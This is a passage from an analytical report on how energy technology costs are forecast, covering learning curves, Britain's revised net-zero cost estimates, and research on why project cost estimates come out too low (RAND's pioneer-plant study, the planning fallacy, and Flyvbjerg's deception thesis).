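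The reply works well for solar panels and batteries, which have decades of data. It is much weaker for a technology with ten years of falling prices, because some of those prices will stop falling and the backtest includes few cases where that happened.

It is also unclear whether more output causes lower costs. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, so lower costs can also increase output, and research may lower costs even if output does not grow. Way and colleagues agree that experience does not reduce costs directly and treat it as a proxy for effort and research. They repeated their calculations with Moore's law and reached similar conclusions. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite a study of Second World War production in which stimulating demand did reduce prices, but Wright's law predicted those prices about as well as a simple time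 trend did.

Whether costs fall with time (Moore's law) or with cumulative production (Wright's law) matters relatively little for a budget. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12–15 under Wright's, a small difference compared with the range around either figure. The distinction matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology early, because if costs fall with time alone, it could wait and buy later at the lower price.

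The backtests of Wright's law have a related weakness because they use actual later output, which no forecaster could have known. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated growth in the technologies most important for decarbonisation. However, Moore's law needs no output forecast, and its errors in Lafond and colleagues' tests were highly correlated with those of Wright's law. Using actual output therefore doesn't seem to have given Wright's law much of an advantage.

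Cheap solar panels do not guarantee a cheap electricity system, because levelised cost leaves out the storage and power lines that a grid needs when the sun isn't shining. Way and colleagues' system model includes both. Its storage consists of enough batteries to hold a fifth of a day's average generation, additional flow batteries, and enough fuel made from surplus electricity to back up the grid for a month each year. In the model, grids in 2050 cost about $670 billion a year in the fast transition and $530 billion with continued fossil fuels, but the system as a whole costs about $400 billion a year less in the fast transition.

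The study assumed that grid costs per unit would stay level, and called this pessimistic. The German grid plan suggests it was not, since an unchanged network there became 23% to 30% more expensive in real terms within a few years. If grids everywhere cost 30% more in both scenarios, the extra grid spending in the fast transition would rise from $140 billion to $182 billion a year, reducing the saving by about a tenth. Higher grid costs alone are therefore unlikely to make the fast transition more expensive overall, though they could easily do so in a country with a smaller saving.

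### Solar, wind and battery costs since 2021

Clean technologies became more expensive in some years. A shortage of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar cells, raised the price of solar modules in 2021, and expensive lithium raised battery prices in 2022. The average battery pack in BloombergNEF's annual survey cost $151 per kilowatt-hour in 2022, up 7% in real terms and the first rise since its records began in 2010.

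The rises in solar module and battery prices did not last. The International Energy Agency reported that spot prices for solar modules fell by almost half in 2023, and BloombergNEF's average battery price fell to $115 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and $108 in 2025. A developer who had signed contracts for 2022 assuming that prices would only fall would still have gone over budget, even though the long-term decline later resumed.

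Experts were again too cautious about batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which point to a battery price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The paper says prices reached that level in 2024. BloombergNEF's figures are slightly higher, but the experts were still off by about 25 years.

The paper's own forecast combines a learning rate of 28% with production growth of 60% a year to get a price of $27 in 2050. The price would fall from $100 to $27 after about four doublings of cumulative output, which would take only six years at that growth rate. The forecast must therefore depend on growth slowing sharply or on something else stopping the price from falling. Even when a learning rate fits past prices almost perfectly, the forecast still depends on a guess about growth.

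Higher interest rates have had a more lasting effect than the shortages. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data for 2022, the average solar investor had to recover about 8% of the investment each year, plus 1% for running costs. If higher financing costs raise the 8% to 10%, solar electricity costs 22% more (11/9), even with the same panels. Falling interest rates had lowered financing costs in most countries from the 1990s to 2020. A learning curve fitted to levelised costs includes that fall in the effect of experience, so it probably overstates how fast the technology itself was improving.

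Baumgärtner and Farmer avoid this by forecasting each component separately. For solar, the module and the rest of the installation have both become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. For onshore wind, turbines have become 4% cheaper each year, but foundations, installation, permits and other costs have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If those trends continue, wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never less than about $35.

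This brings back the idea that wind costs have a floor. In 2022 Way and colleagues, who included Farmer, wrote that they knew of no empirical evidence for floor costs. The floors in older models were largely guesses. The new one is based on decades of data on one group of costs, but it still assumes that nobody will find a cheaper way to install turbines.

Integrated assessment models have improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 recent scenarios with their own forecasts for 2040 and found that the two mostly agreed on wind costs. For solar, 85% of the scenarios were above their central forecast, but much of that gap disappeared when they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting costs. The spread of the scenarios is still too narrow. If it matched the uncertainty in Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast, about 15% of the solar scenarios would be below the forecast's 15th percentile,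 but none are. In *Clean technology cost projections*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) compiled projections from 114 studies and likewise judged many of them too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries.

### Electrolysers and geothermal power

The cost of electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, fell faster than expected for a while. In Meng and colleagues' test, at least one of the two types was cheaper in 2019 than the central forecasts. In 2022 *Water electrolysis*, a long review of the technology, reported that prices were widely expected to keep falling. Instead, the International Energy Agency raised its estimate for an installed alkaline electrolyser from about $1,700 per kilowatt in 2023 to about $2,000 in 2024. BloombergNEF then more than tripled its forecast of the cost of electrolytic hydrogen in 2050 because it expected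 electrolysers to stay expensive.

Forecasters had less evidence on electrolysers than on solar. Way and colleagues' method also did worse on electrolysers than on its other technologies, although its wide forecast ranges allowed for this. Much of the optimism about electrolyser costs also depended on projects that nobody has built. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) reports that developers had announced 520 GW of electrolysers by 2024 but had made final investment decisions on only 20 GW. The industry had installed about 24 GW by then, most of it to make chlorine. At a learning rate of 20%, building all 520 GW would reduce costs by about 64%, while building only the 20 GW would reduce them by about 18%.

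Atouife and Jenkins show that the forecast also depends on what counts as experience. Alkaline electrolysers are the older type, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers are newer and use scarce metals such as platinum and iridium. At a 20% learning rate, cumulative capacity must grow 8.6-fold to halve the cost of the PEM stack, the core of the machine. If only PEM capacity counts, starting from 1.1 GW, this requires adding about 8 or 9 GW at a cost of about $3 billion. If both types count, starting from almost 24 GW, it requires adding about 180 GW at a cost of about $60 billion.

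Neither assumption is obviously wrong, since the two types use different materials and suppliers but some knowledge probably passes between them. With the same learning rate, the two assumptions give a twentyfold difference in the investment needed, which is a good reason to distrust any single learning curve for a young technology. Even the cheaper case would not halve the price of a hydrogen plant, because most of the cost is in supporting equipment, engineering and construction. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of only 10% for these, and some of the experience gained may not carry over between countries.

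Geothermal power is another reason for caution about optimistic cost forecasts. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) assembled data on all 514 plants built over seventy years, including costs for 206 of them. Costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity (90% confidence interval roughly 3% to 41%). Developers used the hottest and most accessible sites first, so part of the rise reflects poorer sites rather than worse technology. In the United States, however, costs fell by 18% per doubling.

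Yet the International Energy Agency's 2024 geothermal report, which drew on expert opinion, projected that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Even if costs fell at the American rate with each doubling of capacity, an 80% drop would take about eight doublings, or a 275-fold increase. New designs start from a small base, so their first doublings will come quickly, but eight in about a decade would be exceptional.

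Mueller and colleagues therefore ask experts to rate how complex the new geothermal designs are and how much they must be customised for each site, rather than to estimate their future cost. Complex, customised technologies have tended to have lower learning rates than simple, standardised ones such as solar panels. On this basis, the new designs may become cheaper within some countries but are unlikely to match the worldwide fall in solar costs.

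Such ratings seem most useful where price data are scarce, because an engineer can judge a design's complexity before many units exist. However, they are only a rough guide. Way and colleagues note that modularity, a related trait, explains little of the variation in how fast technologies improve.

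## How estimates of the whole transition's cost have changed

Analysts combine forecasts for dozens of technologies to estimate the cost of decarbonising a whole country. Britain is a useful case because official bodies there have revised their estimates several times and published many of their assumptions. Britain's climate advisers now expect the net cost of reaching net zero emissions by 2050 to be about two-thirds lower than they expected in 2020.

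### How analysts build a national estimate

The advisers compare two versions of the British economy up to 2050. In one, the country reaches net zero, meaning that it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. In the other, the baseline, it makes no further progress. The share of electric cars stays at about 3%, every new home gets a gas boiler, and companies build 35 GW of new gas plants. For each version, analysts forecast how many vehicles, heating systems and power plants people will buy, multiply these by unit costs, and add fuel and maintenance. Then:

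Net cost = cost of the net-zero economy − cost of the baseline economy

The baseline is what would be spent without the transition, and leaving it out would treat petrol cars, boilers and gas as free. The method described in the Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) excludes taxes and subsidies because they are transfers. It counts the full cost of an asset in the year it is built and leaves out the return that investors require. The committee adds 11% to the investment cost of the electricity system to allow for optimism bias.

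Suppose a million homes replace worn-out boilers with heat pumps that cost £12,000 each. New boilers would have cost £3,000, and each home saves £200 a year in running costs for 15 years. Gross investment is £12 billion, extra investment over the baseline is £9 billion, and the net cost to society is £6 billion. If the government pays £7,500 towards each heat pump, the cost to the public budget is £7.5 billion. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these figures as the cost of the programme.

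*Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025), a report by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, puts the net cost of the transition between 2025 and 2050 at £116 billion in 2025 prices. This is £720 billion of investment beyond the baseline, minus £604 billion saved in running costs. The cost to the public budget is £803 billion, nearly seven times as much. About two-thirds of that is lost tax revenue, mostly fuel duty that drivers of electric cars will not pay. This lost revenue adds nothing to the cost to society, because drivers gain what the Treasury loses, but the government still has to raise the money elsewhere or tax driving in some other way.

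The transition can also cost the public budget more than it costs society as a whole when only investment and running costs are counted. In the watchdog's 2021 estimate, as presented by Todd (2024), the public sector bears 27% of the costs but receives only 3% of the savings, most of which come from vehicles. Its net cost is £344 billion, compared with £321 billion for the whole economy.

That £321 billion was the difference between £1,408 billion of costs and £1,086 billion of savings. Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* records that the Daily Mail and the Sun reported in their headlines that decarbonisation would cost £1.4 trillion. Readers of those headlines would have had no reason to think that the forecast also included more than £1 trillion of savings.

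### Revisions since 2008

| Estimate | Target for 2050 | Period | Price year | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee, 2008 | 80% cut in emissions | The year 2050 | – | 1–2% of GDP |
| Climate Change Committee, 2019 | Net zero | The year 2050 | – | 1–2% of GDP |
| Climate Change Committee, 2020, as used by the fiscal watchdog in 2021 | Net zero | 2020–2050 | 2019 | £321 billion |
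| Climate Change Committee, 2025 | Net zero | 2025–2050 | 2023 | £108 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP a year |
| The same estimate, as used by the fiscal watchdog in 2025 | Net zero | 2025–2050 | 2025 | £116 billion |
| Climate Change Committee, 2026 | Net zero | 2025–2050 | 2023 | 0.2% of GDP a year, with tests from 0.0% to 0.5% |

The committee gave the same range in 2019 as in 2008, despite a stricter target, because important technologies had become cheaper than it expected. The range's percentages are for a single year, so they are not directly comparable with the later totals.

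For the same years and in the same prices, the net cost fell 64%, from £320 billion in the 2020 estimate to £116 billion in the 2025 one. The 2020 estimate was originally £321 billion. Adjusting it for inflation raised the total and leaving out 2020–2024 lowered it, and these effects apparently almost cancelled out.

The Office for Budget Responsibility attributes the reduction to faster falls in the cost of some renewable technologies, higher near-term gas prices and changes in the committee's modelling. Total extra investment fell from about £1.3 trillion to £720 billion, and transport probably explains more than half of that fall. The office's *Fiscal risks report* (2021), which used the committee's 2020 pathway, included £332 billion of extra investment in road transport. In the 2025 pathway, transport needs £60 billion less investment than the baseline, because the committee expects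 electric vehicles to become cheaper to buy than petrol ones. Expected savings on running costs also shrank, from about £1 trillion to £604 billion, but by less than investment did.

Each update also moves recent progress into the baseline. The 2020 baseline had very few electric cars in 2050, while the 2025 baseline has about a million. It also includes Hinkley Point C and replaces 46 GW of existing wind and solar capacity as it wears out. Leaving out past spending is reasonable for deciding what to do next, since it is a sunk cost, but it means the total can fall simply because some of the work is finished.

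The energy writer David Turver compares the £108 billion with an earlier estimate of £1.5 trillion for an 80% cut (Turver (2025), in *The Cost of Net Zero*). The fall looks more remarkable because the earlier figure was for a weaker target, but the later figure excludes all spending before 2025, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much the committee revised its estimate.

The estimated cost to the public budget fell less, from £1.1 trillion (29% of GDP) in 2021 to £803 billion (21% of GDP) in 2025. A lower estimate of lost tax revenue accounts for about four of the eight or nine percentage points of this fall. Governments had repeatedly frozen fuel duty, so there was less future revenue to lose as drivers switched to electric cars. This lowers the measured cost of the transition without improving the public finances, because the Treasury had already given up the money. City AM's *UK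 fiscal watchdog puts cost of reaching net zero at £1.4 trillion* gives a figure of 21% of GDP for 2021, but that is the effect on public debt and is not comparable with the 2025 figure.

### How fuel prices and the cost of capital change the result

The net cost is a fairly small difference between two large sums. The estimate of £116 billion would double if extra investment were 16% higher than forecast, and fall to zero if savings were 19% higher. The non-nuclear projects that Greig and colleagues studied had a mean overrun of 17%, so a 16% overrun would be ordinary, although higher costs in the baseline could offset part of it.

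In 2026 the committee tested what would happen if it changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Net cost per year, 2025–2050 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% of GDP |
| Oil and gas prices spike in 2040 as they did in 2022 | 0.0% |
| Heat pumps are cheaper | 0.1% |
| Vehicle batteries are cheaper after 2035 | 0.2% |
| Transmission lines are more expensive | 0.4% |
| Offshore wind is more expensive for some years | 0.4% |
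| Offshore wind stays more expensive | 0.5% |

The real range is probably wider than 0.0% to 0.5%, because several assumptions can be wrong at once. Offshore wind farms and power lines both need copper, steel and high-voltage cables, so their costs are likely to rise together. Adding the two increases would put the net cost at about 0.7% of GDP, but the committee advises against combining results because it has not modelled how they interact. It also points out that developers would build less offshore wind if it became too expensive, which its tests do not allow for.

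*Implications of uncertainty in technology cost projections for least-cost decarbonized electricity systems* (Duan and Caldeira, 2023) modelled the US electricity system with every combination of low, middle and high costs for six technologies. With emission cuts of more than 90%, the system cost 38% less on average when all six were cheap than when all six were expensive. Geothermal power dominated the least-cost mix when only geothermal became cheap, but the model stopped using it when its competitors also became cheap.

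For the fuel-price test, the committee assumed that household gas costs rise by about 160% and petrol by about 50%, then return to normal over seven years. In the first year, the economy's running costs rise by about 70% in the baseline but only 20% in the net-zero economy. One such shock would eliminate the net cost over the whole 26 years. Cheaper fossil fuels would raise the net cost, but the committee did not publish a test of that.

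The timing of a fossil-fuel price shock also matters. Britain faced another one in 2026 because of the war in Iran, according to the UK government's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* (2026). But most British cars and boilers still burn oil or gas, so a shock now raises costs in both versions of the economy and changes the difference between them much less than one in 2040 would. The Climate Change Committee cites an earlier finding by the fiscal watchdog that continued reliance on gas would leave the country over 40% more exposed to a gas price spike in the late 2020s, but five times as exposed in the late 2040s.

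The cost of capital matters because a net-zero economy spends more at the start to save money later. Frilingou, Van de Ven and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regional impacts on decarbonisation under evolving financing conditions for energy technologies* that many global models use the same cost of capital for every technology and region, which can bias their results.

Britain's headline figure does not discount future savings, so it leaves out the cost of capital. The annual net cost peaks at £35 billion in 2029, becomes a saving in 2041 and reaches a saving of £38 billion in 2050. If costs move in straight lines between those points and the 2050 saving then continues every year, total savings overtake total costs in 2054, matching the committee's result. Discounting at 3.5% a year, the government's standard rate, raises the total net cost to 2050 from £116 billion to about £160 billion. It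 also delays break-even to about 2063, and at 7% the savings never repay the investment.

On these rough assumptions, net zero goes from a long-run net saving to a net cost when the discount rate rises to between 5% and 6%, before counting any benefit to health or the climate. In its cost-benefit analysis, the committee tested only a lower rate, 2.5%. As with fuel prices, it published only the test that makes net zero look better.

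### Which assumptions can already be tested

Some of the 2025 assumptions already look wrong, although not all in the same direction.

| Assumption in the 2025 estimate | Evidence so far | Likely effect on net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore wind costs 25% more to build than the government had estimated, but the increase disappears by 2030 | The government now expects building costs in 2030 to be about double its 2023 estimate | Higher |
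| New gas plants in the baseline cost what the government estimated in 2023 | Its estimate has since risen by 51% in real terms | Lower |
| Electric cars cost no more to buy than petrol cars by 2026–2028 | The difference fell from 33% in 2024 to 19% in September 2025 | Little change so far |
| Heat pumps deliver 2.81 units of heat per unit of electricity | 169 monitored systems averaged 3.86 | Possibly lower |
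| Oil and gas prices stay roughly level after 2030 | Prices spiked in 2022 and 2026 | Lower, if spikes continue after 2030 |

Auctions give the clearest evidence on offshore wind. Developers accepted an average guaranteed price of £51 per megawatt-hour in 2022, made no bids in the following round, and accepted £80 in 2024 and £89 in January 2026 (all in 2023 prices). The like-for-like increase since 2022 is probably larger than 75%, because the newest contracts last 20 years instead of 15, which lets developers bid lower. The latest price is still 55% below that of the first auction round. Guaranteed prices include profit and financing costs, so they are not a direct test of the committee's construction cost estimates.

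Forecasts for electric cars have mostly been too cautious. In 2021 the Office for Budget Responsibility expected them to make up 16% of new car sales by 2025–26, but they reached nearly a fifth in 2024. In the committee's 2020 pathway, electric cars did not match petrol cars on purchase price until 2030. At the recent pace, their price premium could plausibly fall from 19% to zero by 2028, although it is harder to close the gap in average prices than to close it for a few models.

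The heat-pump evidence is weaker. A pump that delivers 3.86 units of heat per unit of electricity, instead of 2.81, uses 27% less electricity for the same heat, but owners volunteered their data, and those who monitor their heating closely probably run it well. The committee assumes a heat pump will cost £7,520 to buy in 2050, excluding work on the rest of the house, while Britain's electricity system operator assumes about £4,100. Both figures are forecasts, so the gap between them shows only how uncertain the cost is. Only about 1% of British homes have heat pumps, and installers may get much faster with practice.

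The largest savings come in the 2040s, so nobody can test those estimates yet. Nor can anyone test the estimated cost of equipment that captures carbon dioxide or removes it from the air, which becomes the transition's largest cost in that decade. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility, international carbon capture projects have cost more and captured less than planned, so the estimate for this equipment seems more likely to be too low than too high. By 2035 the government will know much more about what it has spent than about what it will save, and even in 2050 the baseline will still be an estimate.

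### Whether the official totals are too low or too high

Turver argues that the committee's low total depends on "heroic estimates" of the cost of renewables and on low costs of capital. He is right about offshore wind, at least for now. When the committee used the government's much higher wind costs and assumed they would last, the net cost rose to 0.5% of GDP a year, more than double the central estimate. An error in wind costs alone would therefore not make the net cost enormous.

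His point about capital is harder to dismiss, because the committee's total for the whole economy leaves out the returns investors require. A reader therefore can't use that total to work out what households and companies will pay. Some of an investor's return is a transfer, but the rest compensates for waiting and taking risks, which is a real cost. The committee does include these returns when it calculates the cost per unit of electricity, and it finds that low-carbon power stays cheaper than power in the baseline even if wind farms or grids are expensive.

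Critics made a broader objection in 2021. The Global Warming Policy Forum's *Office for Budget Responsibility has failed in its statutory duties to assess* (2021) complained that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) relied on the committee's optimistic costs, and that the true cost could be well above £1.4 trillion. Net Zero Watch's *OBR turns a blind eye to Net Zero policy risks* adds that moving resources into less productive forms of energy could make the economy stagnate or shrink. The £1.4 trillion figure is a poor starting point because it ignores the savings. The OBR does leave out the effect on growth, since in 2025 it still assumed that the transition has no direct effect on productivity. But it found few rigorous studies and said that the effect could go either way, so the critics have not shown that this omission makes the total too low.

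The 2025 estimate already includes cheap electric cars, so assuming much cheaper batteries after 2035 barely changes it. Cars are the best example supporters of net zero have for their argument that official totals exaggerate the cost, but cheaper heat pumps would lower the estimate more, from a net cost of 0.2% of GDP to 0.1%.

Supporters also object that a net cost leaves out the damage that lower emissions prevent. The committee included this avoided damage in 2026, in what Lempriere (2026, *CCC*) describes as its first full cost-benefit analysis of the target. It found benefits 3.3 times as large as costs, and a net benefit of £1,580 billion in present value.

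Nearly all of that net benefit depends on the value placed on avoided emissions. The government's low and high carbon values are 50% below and 50% above its central one, and using them changes the net benefit to £790 billion and £2,370 billion respectively. This implies that the avoided emissions are worth about £1,580 billion at the central value, which is the whole net benefit. Better health and the other benefits roughly equal the discounted net cost.

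The official carbon values are also based on the cost of meeting climate targets, not on the harm emissions cause, so using them to justify a target is partly circular. The committee's test with Canadian estimates of climate damage is more convincing. In that test, benefits were still 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as costs, and the net benefit was £630 billion to £1,560 billion.

However, most of this benefit goes to people outside Britain. Evans (2025), in *OBR*, contrasts the falling cost of net zero with the rising cost of unchecked warming, which the Office for Budget Responsibility thinks could add 56% of GDP to British public debt by the early 2070s. Britain cannot avoid much of that by cutting its own emissions, because the damage depends on global emissions. The comparison supports a global agreement to cut emissions, but a finance minister can't count the avoided damage as money to pay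 for Britain's own transition.

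## Why estimates come out too low: theory, experiments and interviews

Researchers disagree about why estimates come out too low, and how to correct an estimate depends on why it was wrong. The Climate Change Committee, for example, adds 11% to the cost of investment in Britain's electricity system to allow for optimism bias. This makes sense if estimators sincerely underestimate the difficulties, but less sense if they know the real cost and hide it, because they can lower the figure to which the 11% applies.

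The Niagara Tunnel in Ontario shows why the question is hard to settle. Ontario Power Generation approved the tunnel, which carries water to a hydropower station, in 2004 for C$985 million. It was finished in 2013, three and a half years late, at about C$1.5 billion. By its own analysis, the company had set aside enough contingency for a 90% chance of meeting its targets on the tunnelling contract. The boring machine then advanced 6 metres a day instead of nearly 15, and the company blamed the rock. Flyvbjerg and Budzier answer that bad ground is a familiar risk, so the root cause is whatever led the planners to allow so little for it.

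The planners may have known too little about the ground, been too hopeful, or wanted a low figure to get the tunnel approved. The owner may also have chosen this project over others because its estimate happened to be too low.

| Explanation | What the estimator does | Where overruns should be largest | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature design | Leaves out items that nobody has designed yet | New technology, early estimates | Large overruns on familiar plants with finished designs |
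| Optimism bias | Believes a scenario that is too favourable | Projects that planners judge for themselves | Planners who privately expected a higher cost |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Gives a figure lower than the one they believe | Projects competing for other people's money | Private forecasts that match the published ones |
| Selection | Makes honest errors in both directions | Many proposals with uncertain costs | Rejected projects with equally low estimates |

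A single overrun can be consistent with every explanation in the table. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need data on many estimates or evidence of what the estimators believed.

### RAND's study of pioneer plants

The most detailed evidence on immature design comes from private industry. In 1978 the research organisation RAND began studying, for the US Department of Energy, why the estimated cost of synthetic fuel plants kept rising. Estimates had risen sharply in real terms for all ten energy projects it first examined, and three of the four completed plants performed poorly. Because ten projects were too few for statistical analysis, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) studied comparable chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. They obtained confidential data on 44 plants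 from 34 companies, including 106 usable cost estimates for 40 plants.

In the 1981 study, Merrow and his co-authors first removed the effects of events that an estimator could not control, such as unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. They also removed the effects of the owner's changes to the plant's capacity or products. Together these explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. RAND's earlier literature review, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), had listed scope changes among the main causes of error. The 1981 study defined scope changes more narrowly. For example, if engineers discovered that a process needed an extra cleaning step, the study classified this as an estimating error. Researchers who attribute overruns to evolving scope would probably classify many of these cases differently.

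After the adjustments, estimates made during research and development averaged 49% of the actual cost, so a plant with a typical early estimate cost about twice as much as expected. The average rose to 62%, 78% and 83% at successive stages, and to 93% for the most detailed estimates. The industry conventionally assumed an average of 100% at every stage.

Merrow and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predicted the error, and arrived at this equation:

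Estimate / actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297U − 0.0213I − 0.0114S + 0.00111C − 0.0401D

U is the percentage of the plant's cost spent on commercially unproven technology. I is a rating of problems with impurities, from 0 to 5, and S is the number of linked process steps. C is the percentage of three minor items, such as the initial stock of materials, that the estimate includes. D is a rating of how poorly defined the project is, from 2 (engineering complete and the site fully studied) to 8 (no engineering and no site). The coefficient on D is 0.0401, but it rises to 0.0636 if the process is still in development.

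The table applies the equation to hypothetical plants with six process steps and one of the three minor items in the estimate.

| Plant and stage | Estimate as a share of actual cost | Implied overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar technology, no impurity problems, fully defined (D = 2) | 101% | −1% |
| Half the cost in unproven technology, moderate impurity problems (I = 3), fully defined (D = 2) | 80% | 25% |
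| The same new plant, still in development and poorly defined (D = 6) | 50% | About 100% |

The bias disappears once the design of a familiar plant is finished. If the process is new, finishing the design removes most of the expected overrun but leaves about 25%, presumably because engineers can complete the design without knowing how the process will behave.

The equation explains 83% of the variation in the errors, but that figure probably overstates its accuracy. RAND tried many other variables first, then fitted and tested the equation on the same estimates, many of which were for the same plants. Company engineers also rated the impurity problems after they knew how each plant had turned out. Merrow and colleagues themselves warn against treating the coefficients as exact for other plants.

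The results do not rule out optimism or deception either, since an unfinished design makes both easier. Merrow and colleagues point out that once an item and its specification are in the plans, an estimator has a professional duty to price it reasonably. When details are missing, the estimator can choose among assumptions and may choose optimistic ones. Early estimates often assumed an imaginary site that RAND called "Anytown, U.S.A.", which routinely turned out cheaper than any real site.

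### What the RAND results suggest for carbon capture and hydrogen

Carbon capture and hydrogen plants resemble RAND's sample more than they resemble wind or solar farms. Many carbon capture plants use a liquid to absorb carbon dioxide from exhaust gas, then clean the liquid and reuse it. RAND found that impurities were a particular problem in processes with this kind of recycling. Most of the cost of a hydrogen plant is in supporting equipment, engineering and construction rather than the factory-built electrolyser, and an immature design can do as much damage there as it did at the Darlington reactor.

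RAND's coefficients come from petrochemical, refining and minerals plants of the 1960s and 1970s, so estimators can't use them to set the contingency for a hydrogen plant today. The direction of the effects is more likely to apply to new plants, which is a reason to doubt that the low average overruns recorded for a few hydrogen and carbon capture projects will hold for a large programme of new designs.

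Construction cost is only part of the risk. More than half of the plants RAND studied missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. If a plant costs 25% more than budgeted and runs at 50% of capacity instead of the planned 90%, its capital cost per unit of output is 2.25 times the forecast (1.25 × 0.9 / 0.5), although its recorded construction overrun is only 25%.

### The planning fallacy

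The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own task will take, even though they know that similar tasks have taken longer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, a series of experiments mostly with students.

In the best-known study, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their final-year theses. On average they expected to need 34 days but took 55.5, an overrun of about 64%. They also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 49 days, which was still less than the students took on average. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

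In other experiments, Buehler and colleagues looked for the reason by asking people to think aloud while making a prediction. Participants talked mostly about their plans and hardly mentioned earlier tasks. They blamed past delays on one-off events, such as a broken computer, which made the delays seem irrelevant to the next task. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience to the current prediction. It also disappeared when people predicted how long somebody else would take, in which case they tended to expect too much delay.

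These experiments isolate optimism better than data on power plants can. Every student had to write a thesis, so nobody had selected theses for their low estimates. No student won funding by promising an early date, although some may have wanted to impress the researchers. Sincere people with relevant experience can therefore repeatedly err in the same direction.

The experiments cannot show how much optimism adds to the cost of a reactor. A student works alone, predicts a date rather than a price, and has no cost engineers, lenders or regulators to check the answer. Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, doubts that results from such simple settings apply to professionals, whose job includes finding and correcting errors. *Backward planning*, a later psychology paper, reports that researchers have also found the bias in work tasks, but writing a report for an employer is still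 very different from building a dam.

Expertise doesn't always prevent low estimates. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team, which included an expert on such projects, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked the expert about similar teams, he recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. One anecdote proves little, but it shows how a professional can have the right information and still leave it out of an estimate.

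The difference between predicting for oneself and for others might also help explain why experts were too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries, because most of them were forecasting the progress of other people's factories. The wind surveys count against this idea, because company experts were about as accurate as academics and officials.

### Flyvbjerg's argument for deception

Flyvbjerg first made his case with the 258 transport projects that his critics later attacked. *Cost Underestimation in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) found that 86% of these projects went over budget and that the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. They reject honest error as the explanation because random errors should produce about as many overestimates as underestimates. They also argue that forecasters who make honest mistakes should improve, but overruns had not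 shrunk in 70 years.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reject optimism as the main cause, because they find it hard to believe that a whole profession could deceive itself for so long. Promoters gain from a low estimate and are rarely penalized for being wrong. The researchers conclude that lying explains the pattern best, although they say they have not proved this conclusively.

Their first reason is weaker than it looks, because honest errors need not cancel out. An item that nobody has thought of can only add to the total, and a base estimate without contingency is usually too low. The base estimate in the Australian government's example had about an 85% chance of being too low, almost the same as the share of projects over budget in Flyvbjerg's data. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that governments could produce such a record by approving base estimates without contingency. Flyvbjerg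 would reply that planners should allow for this. That is a fair criticism of their methods, but it doesn't show that they lied.

The evidence on learning is also limited. The researchers knew the year of the decision to build for only 111 of the projects, and found no statistically significant trend (p = 0.22). A modest improvement could go undetected in a sample that size, and projects may have become harder as methods got better.

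Estimators also need feedback to learn, but the dams that Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied took more than eight years on average from approval to operation, by which time an estimator may have changed jobs. Some companies that RAND approached could not assemble reasonably complete data on even one of their own plants. An organisation with such poor records could repeat its estimating mistakes for decades even if nobody lied.

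The plants RAND studied also pose a problem for the argument, because their owners were private companies spending mostly their own money, and the estimates were still far too low. Managers compete for their company's capital, so they too have a reason to make their projects look cheap. But RAND expected much less deliberate underestimation there than in government-funded work, and the bias varied largely with the technology and the state of the design.

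A better test compares projects whose promoters have different incentives. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that American cities compete for federal rail grants, whereas states receive most highway money by formula, so rail promoters gain more from a low estimate. Rail projects did have larger average cost overruns (45%) than road projects (20%). But railways also tend to be more complicated than roads, so immature designs would also lead to larger overruns on rail projects.

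Results from other countries are mixed. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) reviews a Swedish audit in which eight road projects overran by 86% on average and seven rail projects by 17%, the opposite order. It also cites a study by Nijkamp and Ubbels, which found that overruns were no more than 20% and that strategic behaviour played no major role, and one by Odeck, which found an average overrun of only 7.9%. If the temptation to lie exists everywhere, either something restrained it in these places or it was never the main cause of low estimates.

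Flyvbjerg has since moderated his position. He and Budzier say in their report on dams that optimism explains more where political pressure is low and misrepresentation explains more where it is high. This is more plausible than a single cause, but they offer no measure of political pressure. Without one, a researcher could label any large overrun "political" afterwards.

### What forecasters told interviewers

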